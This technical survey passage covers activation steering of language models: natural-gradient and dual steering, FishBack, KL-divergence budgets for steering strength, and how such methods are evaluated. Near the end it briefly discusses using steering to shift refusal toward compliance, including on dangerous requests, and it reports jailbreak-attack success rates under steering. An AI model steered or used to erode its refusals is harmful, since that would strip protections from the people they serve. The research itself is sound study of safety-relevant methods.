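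$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad q^\top\delta = \rho$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ turns this into a problem without a constraint. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta - \nu(q^\top\delta - \rho)$ to zero gives $G\delta = \nu q$. If $G$ is invertible, $\delta$ is a multiple of $G^{-1}q$, and the constraint determines which multiple:

$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1}q}\,G^{-1}q, \qquad \tfrac12\,\delta^{\star\top} G\,\delta^\star = \frac{\rho^2}{2\,q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

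This is the natural-gradient step. Wang and colleagues derive it with a pseudoinverse because $G$ may have null directions, and Picozzi derives it with damping. Replacing $G$ with the identity matrix gives the Euclidean choice, a step along $q$.

At the earlier layer of the three-token model, take the probe $\beta = (1, 0)$, which reads the log-odds of the first token against the third. Then $q = (2, 0)$. To raise the reading by 0.2, the first coordinate of the step must be 0.1, but the second can take any value. The Euclidean step leaves the second at zero and has a predicted KL divergence of 0.0042 nats. The step (0.1, 0.35) minimizes the predicted divergence, at 0.00175 nats.

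The second coordinate helps because it keeps the second token's probability from falling. Raising only the first token's logit takes probability from both of the other tokens, and the second token falls from 20% to 17.3%. The better step also raises the second token's logit just enough to keep its probability at 20%, so almost all of the first token's gain comes from the third token, which the probe compares it with.

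Wang and colleagues prove that, for any other step that meets the target, the extra predicted divergence is half the squared length, under $G$, of its difference from the best step. Errors along directions with small eigenvalues therefore add little divergence. The step (0.1, 0.25) points in a visibly different direction from (0.1, 0.35), but its predicted divergence is 0.00195 nats, only 11% above the minimum. So cosine similarity to the best direction is a poor way to judge a steering vector.

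The Euclidean step's divergence exceeds the minimum by the factor

$$\frac{(q^\top G q)\,(q^\top G^{-1} q)}{(q^\top q)^2}$$

which is 2.4 in the example. It is never below one, and it equals one when $q$ is an eigenvector of $G$. If $\kappa$ is the condition number of $G$, the factor is at most $(\kappa+1)^2/(4\kappa)$, or about 14 in the example. For GPT-2 Small, with a condition number of around 50 million, this limit is over ten million. The limit is therefore no guide to the size of the gain in practice, which depends on how $q$ spreads over the eigenvectors.

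### Dual steering at the final layer

At the final layer $J$ is the identity, and the best small step satisfies $H\delta = \nu\beta$. Since $H\delta$ is the first-order change in the dual coordinates $\phi$, this step moves $\phi$ along the probe. Park and colleagues extend the idea to steps of any size in work published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method, dual steering, follows the line

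$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\,\beta$$

By the first part of their theorem, if one of the final representations with the same probe reading, $\beta^\top\lambda = c$, has the least KL divergence from the original prediction, it lies on this line. The proof uses the exact formula for the divergence, $A(\lambda) - A(\lambda_0) - \phi(\lambda_0)^\top(\lambda - \lambda_0)$, whose gradient with respect to $\lambda$ is $\phi(\lambda) - \phi(\lambda_0)$. At the minimum, no movement that preserves the probe reading can reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be parallel to $\beta$.

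The total change includes the concept change, so minimizing the total does not necessarily minimize the unwanted change. The second part of the theorem uses two further assumptions to separate the concept change from the unwanted change.

The probe assumption is that the concept has probability $\sigma(\beta^\top\lambda + b)$ at every $\lambda$, so fixing the probe reading also fixes the concept's probability. Under the factorisation assumption, the vocabulary consists of neutral tokens, such as "friend", and pairs of tokens that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother". The probability of a paired token is the probability of its pair times the probability of its side of the concept. Wang and colleagues show that this holds exactly when every pair has the same odds. For example, if "mother" is twice as likely as "father", then "aunt" must be twice as likely as "uncle".

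Under these assumptions the total divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = m_0\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{concept}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{off-target})$$

Here $m_0$ is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering, and the off-target distribution counts each pair as one outcome. The first part is the same for every $\lambda$ with the same probe reading, so minimising the total also minimises the second part.

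The three-token model meets both assumptions if the first and third tokens form the pair and the second is neutral. Suppose we work at the final layer and raise the log-odds of the first token against the third by 2. The divergences in the table are in nats.

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token | Total KL | Concept part | Off-target part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – | – |
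| Euclidean steering | 94.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Dual steering | 78.5% | 20% | 1.5% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

Euclidean steering removes most of the neutral token's probability, although the concept is unrelated to that token. A single natural-gradient step from the starting point, scaled up to reach the same log-odds, does almost as well as dual steering, with a total divergence of 0.110 nats compared with 0.108 for dual steering.

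No simple formula gives the $\lambda$ that corresponds to a chosen $\phi$, so Park and colleagues trace the line in small steps. At each step they solve $(H + \alpha I)v = \beta$, scale $v$ to a fixed length, add it to $\lambda$ and recompute $H$. They stop when the concept's probability first reaches 99.99%. The damping term $\alpha I$ makes the path deviate from the straight line in dual coordinates, especially at the start and near the edge of the region that $\phi$ can reach, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the algorithm.

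#### Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with four concepts: changing a base verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and changing English to French. From web text, they kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They made two probes for each concept, one from the difference in average $\lambda$ between the two groups of positions and one from the difference in average $\phi$. They then steered held-out contexts with each probe.

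They compared the methods at equal concept probability on three measures: the total probability of the paired tokens, the off-target KL divergence, and the change in the ranking of off-target tokens. Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better across the concepts and with both probes. The results are curves over the whole course of steering, so the gain can't be summarized as a single ratio.

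In one example, the context ends in "to build and", and the likely continuations are "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering also made these forms more likely, but along the way it gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to".

Results were similar for MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, where the probabilities are over images instead of the vocabulary. When Euclidean steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, a picture of both a cat and a dog became the best match partway through. Dual steering moved the probability from the cat pictures to the corresponding dog pictures.

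Euclidean steering sometimes does well too. Adding $t\beta$ to $\lambda$ multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(t\,\beta^\top w_y)$ before rescaling. If nearly all the probability starts on paired tokens and the probe scores those tokens above the neutral ones, little probability can move to the neutral tokens. Park and colleagues found that this often happened with the probe made from average $\lambda$. For several concepts, Euclidean steering kept the off-target divergence low, though it could still change the ranking of the off-target tokens considerably.

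The same experiments contradict the probe assumption. States on the dual path usually had a lower concept probability than natural contexts with the same probe reading, so holding the reading constant did not keep the concept constant. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the off-target advantage in Gemma. The evidence for that advantage comes from experiments on one language model and one image–text model.

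### Steering from earlier layers

Most steering takes place in the middle of a network, where Wang and colleagues apply the natural-gradient step with the pullback metric. Their method, FishBack, moves the hidden state in 30 steps and updates the direction at each step. The component along $q$ is a fixed share of the step, and the metric determines only the perpendicular part.

Wang's group used the three verb concepts and the same kind of filtered web text, with 50 contexts per concept in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 in Qwen3-8B. Each method had to raise the concept's probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. This probability is the changed verb forms' share of the total probability of both forms. They searched between neighbouring steps for the exact point where each method reached a target and measured off-target KL there, so steering more weakly gave a method no advantage.

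They compared FishBack with five methods:

- CAA adds the difference between average hidden states for two groups of examples.
- ActAdd uses the difference between a single pair of prompts.
- ITI uses probes on individual attention heads.
- ReFT learns an intervention by training.
- Representation Surgery fits an affine map.

The table also includes a Euclidean version of FishBack, which keeps the updated $q$ but drops the correction from the metric. The last row uses the best of the five existing methods for each case. Each cell gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, followed by the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower value. The figures cover all four layers tested in GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

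| Comparison | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean version | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five per case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

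The five existing methods use fixed directions, while FishBack recomputes its direction for each prompt and at every step, so part of its advantage over them may come from the updating. The Euclidean version updates too, so its ratios of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 isolate the metric's contribution. The per-case comparison is a strict test, since nobody knows in advance which method will do best on a prompt, but one of the five existing methods still beat FishBack in about a third of cases.

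Wang and colleagues treat CAA and ActAdd as steering under a Euclidean metric. This is imprecise, because both methods steer with a difference between hidden states, which is already a displacement and needs no metric. That difference may even lie closer to the best direction than $q$ does. In Qwen3-8B, FishBack's margin over CAA was smaller than its margin over the Euclidean version, although the two comparisons cover different cases.

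The ratios cover different cases because a prompt counts only if both methods reach the target. ActAdd reached 13% of the targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its ratio there describes only those few cases. In Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of the targets, depending on the layer, while CAA reached 52% to 55% and the Euclidean version 23% to 36%. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, however, the Euclidean version reached 100% and FishBack 91%.

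To check whether the Jacobian matters, Wang and colleagues also steered at these layers with the output metric $H$ in place of $G$. Off-target KL was higher with $H$ than with $G$, by median factors of 1.35 to 2.7 in GPT-2 Small and 1.4 to 3.6 in Qwen3-8B. The results for Llama-3-8B were inconclusive, with a ratio of 0.98 at layer 8. In the larger models, $H$ left the direction almost parallel to $q$, so steering upstream with it was close to Euclidean steering.

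### Why the gain disappears at some layers

In the larger models, FishBack lost its advantage at the deepest layers tested, about three quarters of the way through the network. Wang and colleagues ran up to 18 comparisons per layer, one for each pairing of a concept with a competing method, and corrected for multiple testing. In Llama-3-8B, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 comparisons at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B the numbers were 15, 18 and 2 of 18. In GPT-2 Small the trend was the opposite, with the number rising from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to all 18 at layer 11.

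Wang's group attributes the loss to a more even metric at the deepest layers, which lowers the upper limit on the gain. Their measurements support this only partly. In Llama-3-8B, FishBack has a clear advantage at layer 16 but almost none at layer 24, although the condition numbers are nearly the same (4,000 and 3,900). Even at 3,900, the upper limit on the gain is still nearly 1,000.

How $q$ aligns with the eigenvectors may matter more. At the deepest layers, the gain over the Euclidean version was larger when $q$ pointed towards directions with a strong effect on the output. The rank correlation there was 0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B, but near zero at the earliest layers. In GPT-2 Small, however, the correlation at layer 11 was −0.41, based on only 28 cases, and Wang's group does not explain this.

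The fixed component along $q$ could also contribute. In the running example, the predicted divergence falls as the second coordinate of the step grows from 0 to 0.35, then rises again. At 0.7, twice the best correction, it is back to 0.0042 nats, the same as for the Euclidean step.

In the larger models, FishBack always makes the perpendicular part 1.7 times as long as the part along $q$. At the deepest layers, the solved directions lay much closer to $q$, with median cosines of 0.82 in Llama-3-8B and 0.87 in Qwen3-8B. FishBack's perpendicular part there was typically 2.5 to 3 times as large as that of the solved direction, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 times at the earliest layers. Some of that excess may be useful, because damping shortens the solved correction. Steering with the unmodified solution at the deepest layers would show how much the fixed ratio matters.

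Picozzi does not hold this share fixed, but also finds the largest gains at early to middle layers and smaller ones near the output. This makes a real decline with depth more plausible, though GPT-2 Small remains an exception.

### Predicting the gain in advance

Picozzi uses the metric to predict how much more output divergence the Euclidean step will cause than the damped natural-gradient step. For a direction $u$, he computes the divergence per unit of squared progress towards the objective and takes the ratio for the two directions:

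$$\Pi_G(u) = \frac{u^\top G u}{(q^\top u)^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\Pi_G(q)}{\Pi_G\big((G+\alpha I)^{-1}q\big)}$$

In the running example, $R$ is 2.4 without damping and 2.3 with damping at 1% of the largest eigenvalue.

He computed $R$ before each intervention in 11 models, for three objectives, three depths and 12 contexts per objective. He then applied both steps at three strengths, adjusting their lengths until they changed the objective equally. Of the 3,564 planned measurements, 3,515 met his criteria. The median ratio of measured to predicted gain was 0.967, and across all measurements the measured gain rose almost in proportion to the predicted gain.

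These measurements are strong evidence that the local formula predicts relative divergence. However, they reuse the same contexts across models, depths and strengths, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The prediction also becomes too optimistic as steps grow.

In a second experiment, on 216 prompts and 16 models, Picozzi recomputed the Euclidean and natural-gradient directions after every accepted step until the log-odds of the preferred answer had risen by a target of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 nats. For each combination of model, objective and target, he added up the KL divergences between successive outputs. The Euclidean totals were 11 to 127 times the natural-gradient totals, and every confidence interval for the ratio lay above one.

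He reports similarly large gains in two models trained to follow instructions. Off-target divergence was 8 to 74 times lower for reducing sycophancy, 30 to 190 times lower for preferring true statements about capital cities and 4 to 550 times lower for writing style. These comparisons match the two methods on average change over 12 prompts, so the change on individual prompts may differ.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

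A gain of 11 to 127 times is hard to compare with FishBack's gain of 1.3 to 2.45 times over its Euclidean version, because the experiments measured different things.

**Objective and step size.** Picozzi follows the exact gradient of the log-odds he wants to change and raises them by at most 0.4 nats along his paths. Wang and colleagues follow a probe that only approximates the concept's probability. Moving from their lowest target, 30%, to their highest, 90%, raises the log-odds by 3 nats. Local formulas are less reliable over a change that large.

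**Damping and approximation.** The two projects set the damping by different rules. In the larger models, Wang's group also solves for the direction within 50 dimensions and then fixes the share along $q$. In the running example, fixing that share at 0.5 gives the step (0.1, 0.17), with a divergence of 0.0024 nats, and reduces the gain from 2.4 to 1.8. Solving more accurately would not necessarily produce tenfold gains, though. The median gain was also only 1.8 in the synthetic softmax models, where the metric could be computed exactly.

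Picozzi's path totals count change across every token and every intermediate step, whereas FishBack's score excludes the concept's tokens and compares only the start and end points. The path totals depend on the number of steps, so they do not measure the divergence between the original and final predictions.

Wang's group keeps only prompts in which concept tokens already have at least 70% of the probability. Park's group found that Euclidean steering could do well in a similar situation. An objective that compares two answers can be used even when neither answer is likely.

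Running both procedures on the same prompts and models would show how much each difference contributes. Until then, the range from 1.3 to 127 can't be treated as a single effect that varies between models.

### Does less KL divergence mean better steering?

The natural-gradient step minimises KL divergence, and these experiments also score it by KL divergence. If the step is small and the metric is accurate, it must therefore beat the Euclidean step. Such a result confirms that the quadratic approximation and the solver work, but it does not show that users would prefer the output.

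FishBack minimises the total divergence, but its score covers only tokens outside the concept, so the score is less circular than it first appears. Wang and colleagues argue that the scored divergence dominates the unwanted part of the total when concept tokens have little probability, and they state that this holds in their contexts. But their selection rule gives concept tokens at least 70% of the probability, so the scored divergence has a weight of at most 30% in their decomposition. The theorem does not guarantee that this divergence falls, so its reduction is an experimental finding.

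The same score can miss leakage because it rescales the neutral tokens' probabilities to sum to one, which removes any change in their total. In the earlier table, Euclidean steering cuts the second token from 20% to 3.7%, but the score would be zero because a single neutral token always rescales to one. Park's measures detect that loss and also include changes in ranking, which neither method directly optimises. However, these measures still depend on the same output distribution.

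KL divergence also doesn't account for what the changed tokens mean, so a harmful change of wording can score the same as a harmless one. Testing factual accuracy or reasoning after steering would be a more independent check on side effects.

#### Beyond verb forms

Verb forms suit the method unusually well because they provide many pairs of single tokens that differ in one feature. Honesty and refusal have no comparable list of token pairs. The factorisation assumption is also harder to justify for these concepts, since an honest answer often differs from a dishonest one in content as well as attitude.

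Wang and colleagues reply that three concepts are enough because, for any concept, the Euclidean step can never do better than the best step under $G$. This is correct for the quadratic formula, but it does not determine how large the gain is, what off-target effect a large step has, or how accurate an approximate solution is. The results at the deepest layers show that an advantage guaranteed in theory can disappear in practice.

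Picozzi covers sycophancy, truthfulness and style as well as grammar, representing each as a preference between supplied answers or continuations. Raising the log-odds of a truthful answer is useful evidence about that preference, but it does not establish that the model will be truthful when it writes its own answer.

#### Longer replies

Small next-token divergences can also add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 200-token reply. A steering step may barely affect the next token but change later ones through attention. For example, a steered model may begin with an apology, as if refusing, and then comply with the request.

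Picozzi's work on updates reused across prompts includes a partial test. He measured the divergence along four reference continuations and found that Euclidean updates caused about three to six times as much as updates that used a reference metric. The test covers more than one token, but the text of each continuation was fixed, so an early change in wording could not lead to a different reply, as it could in ordinary use.

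The metric for whole continuations would address part of this problem by including later predictions in the minimisation. It still needs to be tested on open-ended behaviour, with steered models writing complete replies. Readers could first match the methods on how strongly the intended behaviour appears, then compare the replies for accuracy, fluency and unwanted changes. The test would also show whether reducing KL divergence is worth the extra computation.

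## How strong should steering be?

Standard steering adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Practitioners usually find $\alpha$ by trial and error, and the value rarely suits another setting. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) describes earlier work that searched for a strength separately for each model, layer and attribute. Whether several vectors worked together depended strongly on those choices.

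A fixed coefficient has different effects because $v^\top G v$, the squared length of $v$ under the pullback metric, differs between settings:

- **Layers.** Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, and the normalisation inside each layer divides by their length. The same vector therefore changes a long state's direction less than a short one's.
- **Prompts.** A step that clearly changes an uncertain prediction may barely change a confident one.
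- **Models.** Two models may store their states in different units, so a coefficient of 5 in one has no fixed counterpart in the other.

### A strength for a chosen KL budget

Instead of choosing $\alpha$ directly, we can choose how much KL divergence to allow. For a small step, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\, v^\top G v$. Setting this equal to a budget of $k$ nats gives

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{2k}{v^\top G v}}$$

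If we double the length of $v$, the formula halves $\alpha$, so the step stays the same. Doubling the budget makes the step about 41% longer.

At the earlier layer of the three-token model, take $v = (1, 0)$ and a budget of 0.01 nats. When the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $v^\top G v$ is 0.84, which gives a strength of 0.154 and a true divergence of 0.0096 nats. When the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $v^\top G v$ is 0.078, which gives a strength of 0.505 and a true divergence of 0.0074 nats. Using a strength of 0.505 at the first point would produce a divergence of 0.091 nats, nine times the budget.

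The formula takes much less computation than a natural-gradient step, because it needs only one Jacobian-vector product and no inverse.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence is at most $k$ nats, the probability of any token or set of tokens changes by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. For a budget of 0.01 nats, that is about 7 percentage points.

The formula is unsafe on a plateau, where the local metric underestimates the effect of a long step. In the "cat" and "dog" model at (5, 0), it gives a step of 10.5 towards "dog" for a budget of 0.01 nats. That step reverses the prediction and produces a KL divergence of about 11 nats. A step of 2.7 would be enough to reach the budget.

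### Searching on the measured KL

We can avoid this error, and do without the metric altogether, by measuring the divergence directly:

1. Run the model without steering and store its prediction.
2. Run it with a small strength and compute the KL divergence between the two predictions. Keep doubling the strength until the divergence exceeds the budget.
3. Try the strength halfway between the last value within the budget and the first value above it.
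4. Replace one of the two values with the midpoint, depending on whether the midpoint exceeds the budget. Repeat until the two values are close enough.

Each trial takes one pass through the layers after the steered one, and ten halvings narrow the interval to a thousandth of its width. At the confident point of the three-token model, this search gives a strength of 0.603 instead of 0.505, and the divergence is 0.01 nats.

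At the final layer, the divergence never falls as we move farther in a fixed direction, so the search finds the largest strength within the budget. At an earlier layer, the divergence may rise, fall and rise again, so the search may skip over a region that exceeds the budget. Starting from a small strength makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) use a search of this kind to compare steering vectors fairly. They adjust each vector's strength until the average divergence on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens, is between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. The search never uses the behaviour scores, so the researchers cannot pick a strength that happens to make a vector look effective.

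#### A closed-form limit

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate a strength from a guaranteed upper limit instead. They steer models towards shorter chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Their limit starts from the fact that no eigenvalue of the softmax covariance exceeds ½. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits, it follows that

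$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \tfrac14 \|\Delta z\|^2$$

Let $a$ be the Euclidean length of the logit change per unit of steering strength. If the later layers respond linearly, a strength of $2\sqrt{k}/a$ keeps the KL divergence within $k$. If they respond nonlinearly, Azizi and colleagues add a term for how fast the Jacobian changes, which lowers the allowed strength.

In the three-token model $a = 2$, so a budget of 0.01 nats gives a strength of 0.1 at both points. The limit holds for every possible prediction, so it does not depend on how confident the model is. At the confident point, this strength uses only 4% of the budget.

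In practice the guarantee is weaker. Azizi and colleagues estimate $a$ as the median over 50 hidden states, so about half of those states respond more strongly than the calculation assumes. They also add the vector at every generated token, but their derivation covers a change to only one hidden state. The slack in the inequality may make up for both problems.

### What should the budget cover?

#### The direction of the divergence

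The direction of the KL divergence matters little for a small budget but a great deal for a large one. At the first point of the three-token model, raising the first token's logit without limit makes the divergence from original to steered grow without limit. Because the original model gives that token a probability of 70%, the divergence from steered to original never exceeds 0.36 nats, so a budget of 0.4 nats on this second divergence would allow any steering strength.

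The order reverses when steering introduces an unlikely token. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 50% gives a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats from original to steered and 6.2 nats from steered to original. Limiting the steered-to-original divergence is the stricter safeguard against text that the original model would almost never produce, while limiting the original-to-steered divergence better protects options to which it gave high probability. Luo and colleagues and Azizi and colleagues measure from original to steered, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* measures from steered to original.

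#### One token or a whole reply

Because divergences add up over a reply, we have to decide whether the budget covers each token or the whole reply. If 200 tokens share a budget of 0.01 nats equally, each gets 0.00005 nats. The strength must then be about 14 times smaller than if each token had the full 0.01 nats, since strength is proportional to the square root of the budget.

We can measure the total divergence from the steered model to the original by generating replies with steering and having the original model read the same text. We compute the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token, add these values up over each reply, and average the totals over several replies. The two runs need separate stored states for earlier tokens, because otherwise the original model would read states that steering had already changed. To measure the total in the other direction, we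 generate the replies without steering.

An early change affects the total divergence both at its own token and by leading to different text later. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* separates these two effects in the gradient of the total divergence. It proves that the effect through later text is second order in the size of the steering vectors, so an optimiser can ignore it when the vectors are small. The paper's method uses one Fisher matrix per position, averaged over unsteered replies, and keeps these matrices fixed.

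That result applies to vectors added just before the unembedding. These vectors influence later predictions only through the choice of tokens, not through attention. The paper also states that its bounds do not guarantee accuracy for large interventions.

#### One prompt or many

If we use the same strength for many prompts, we can limit either the average divergence or the largest one. To limit the average, we use the average of $v^\top G v$ over the prompts in the formula. The table shows the results of several rules at the two points of the three-token model, which we treat as equally common prompts. The budget is 0.01 nats throughout.

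| Rule | Strength at 70% | KL at 70% | Strength at 98% | KL at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, per prompt | 0.154 | 0.0096 | 0.505 | 0.0074 |
| Search, per prompt | 0.158 | 0.0100 | 0.603 | 0.0100 |
| One strength, average limit | 0.209 | 0.0172 | 0.209 | 0.0015 |
| One strength, limit on the largest | 0.154 | 0.0096 | 0.154 | 0.0008 |
| Azizi and colleagues' limit | 0.100 | 0.0041 | 0.100 | 0.0004 |

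Limiting the average divergence allows the uncertain prompt to exceed the budget by 72%. With thousands of prompts, a few replies can be badly damaged even when the average is low. Limiting the largest divergence prevents this on the prompts tested, but the most sensitive prompt then determines the strength for all the others. Limiting a high percentile, such as the 95th, is a compromise.

### Strength that changes from token to token

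In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) were early to use KL divergence to set steering strength during generation. They steered Mistral 7B towards a language, a level of formality, or safe or unsafe answers. Steering only the first token often failed. In one example, the Italian vector made the model begin with "Due", Italian for "two", but it continued in English, writing "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at high strength kept the reply in Italian but turned it into nonsense.

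Their method, Dynamic Activation Composition, compares the unsteered prediction with one steered at a strength of 2 before each token. It keeps the most likely tokens from both predictions, rescales their probabilities and computes the divergence between them. The strength for that token is

$$\alpha_i = \min(D_{\mathrm{KL}},\, 2)$$

The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Once a reply contains several Italian words, the model tends to continue in Italian, so the Italian vector changes its prediction less. When Scalena and colleagues steered two properties at once, this method gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. They tested only one model.

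This rule steers more strongly when the divergence is larger, the opposite of how a budget works. That makes sense if the divergence shows that the text still lacks the property. But a vector that badly distorts the prediction also produces a large divergence, and then only the cap of 2 limits the strength. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) presents its rule as a simplified version of this method, but instead picks, from a fixed list, the largest strength that keeps the next-token divergence below a threshold.

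#### Other signals

Several methods vary the strength without measuring the output. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at each steered layer to tell undesired text, such as toxic comments, from neutral text. They multiply the steering strength at each token by the classifier's score, which is between 0 and 1. They report less toxicity for a given loss of performance than the same steering methods achieve without this scaling. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* also trains gates that scale the steering strength, while keeping the steering directions fixed.

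A gate of this kind determines where to steer, but someone still has to choose the maximum strength. A KL budget could set that maximum and would also limit the damage if the classifier mistook harmless text for toxic text.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits how unusual steering can make the hidden state. For each token, it uses the largest strength that keeps the state within a set distance of typical states for the target behaviour, measured relative to how widely those states vary. If no strength brings the state that close, it uses the one that comes closest. This may help keep the state among those the model normally produces, but equally typical states can still lead to very different predictions.

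*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) instead uses labelled examples to set the strength. It estimates the strength that would bring each prediction closest to the correct token, then averages these values into one constant for the whole task. This is practical when correct answers are available, but averaging discards the differences between tokens.

### Angle and norm

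Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Suppose a state has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 5. The state turns by 27 degrees and becomes 12% longer. If the state has length 50, the same vector turns it by only 6 degrees and hardly changes its length.

Some methods rotate the state without changing its length, assuming that the length carries no information about the concept. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* tested this assumption in seven language models and found that concepts are represented mainly in the direction of the state. Classifiers that used only the direction did about as well as those that used the whole state, while classifiers that used only the length stayed close to chance.

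Length still affected the quality of the text. When the paper compared methods that turned hidden states to the same angle, strong steering that kept the states' original length harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text more than steering that let the length increase. So two interventions can express a concept equally strongly and still have different side effects.

This is a reason to choose the angle and the length separately instead of using one coefficient. Measured KL divergence includes the effects of both on the output, so a single limit on it can constrain them together. That limit does not determine which combination of angle and length best expresses the concept.

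### Equal KL or equal concept change?

Researchers can compare two steering methods at the same KL divergence and measure how much the concept changes, or compare them at the same concept change and measure the KL divergence. Wang et al. and Picozzi mostly match the concept change, while Luo et al. match the divergence.

The two comparisons give different numbers for the same advantage. For a small step along $v$ with budget $k$, a concept reading with gradient $q$ changes by

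$$\sqrt{2k}\;\frac{q^\top v}{\sqrt{v^\top G v}}$$

The concept change grows with the square root of the divergence, so a method that needs ten times as much divergence for the same concept change achieves about a third of the change at the same divergence. In the three-token model, the Euclidean step causes 2.4 times as much divergence as the best step for the same increase in the reading. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the Euclidean step raises the reading by 0.31 and the best step by 0.48, a ratio of only 1.55.

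Matching methods on concept change also leaves out prompts where a method never reaches the target. Matching them on divergence keeps those prompts and counts the small concept change as a poor result. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search over strengths to match the methods on coherence, then compares how well the text expresses the intended trait. This comparison is closer to what users care about, but it requires generating and scoring text at every strength tried.

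Steering vectors that cause the same divergence can change behaviour by different amounts. Luo and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-14B with an anti-sycophancy vector, made from the average difference between contrasting examples. The vector raised a logit-based behaviour score by 4.23. Of the random directions that caused the same divergence on neutral prompts, 95% raised the score by less than 2.35.

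They also built vectors from the same examples after randomly reversing some of the contrasts. The more closely these vectors pointed in the original direction, the more they tended to affect behaviour (rank correlation 0.94). KL matching thus controls how much the vectors disturb the model on neutral prompts, and much of the remaining variation in their effect comes from direction.

### When KL divergence is misleading

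A KL budget limits intended and unintended changes alike. If a model refuses a request with 95% probability and we want it to comply with 95% probability, the divergence must be at least 2.65 nats. A budget of 0.01 nats would rule out the change we want. A low divergence may therefore mean that steering failed because the refusal was so probable that the vector hardly changed the output distribution.

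The size of the divergence is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose a model begins its answers with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and steering swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 1.76 nats, although the meaning stays the same. If steering instead raises the probability of complying with a dangerous request from 0.1% to 5%, compliance becomes fifty times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.046 nats.

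Luo and colleagues measure the divergence on neutral prompts, which reduces the first problem. Steering is not meant to change the output on those prompts, so the budget does not restrict the wanted effect elsewhere. But this method does not measure side effects on the prompts where steering is meant to change the output. Wang and colleagues leave the concept's own tokens out of the divergence, which works on those prompts too if someone can list the tokens.

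#### Evidence on fluency and capability

*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that reducing KL divergence preserves capability. Its method, KL-then-steer, trains the model to tolerate steering instead of using weaker steering. During training, it adds random multiples of steering vectors and minimises the divergence from the original, unsteered model on ordinary questions. The vectors still work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) because those prompts differ from the training questions.

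The experiment tested Llama-2-7B-chat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored by GPT-4. The attack in the table starts the model's reply with unsafe text to see whether the model continues it.

| Steering multiplier | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, KL-then-steer | Attack success, original | Attack success, KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
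| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

At the strongest setting, the two models resisted the attack equally well, but the trained model gave better answers. It still scored almost 1.5 points lower than with no steering. The benefit also carried over to a vector against sycophancy. These results support training on KL divergence, but they do not show by how many points a given divergence lowers the score.

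Azizi and colleagues tested more directly how a budget relates to performance. They increased the steering strength in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy started to fall near the strength that their formula gives for a budget of 0.001 nats. At the strength they chose, the average solution shrank from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. This sweep covers only one model and one dataset, so accuracy may start to fall at a different budget in other settings.

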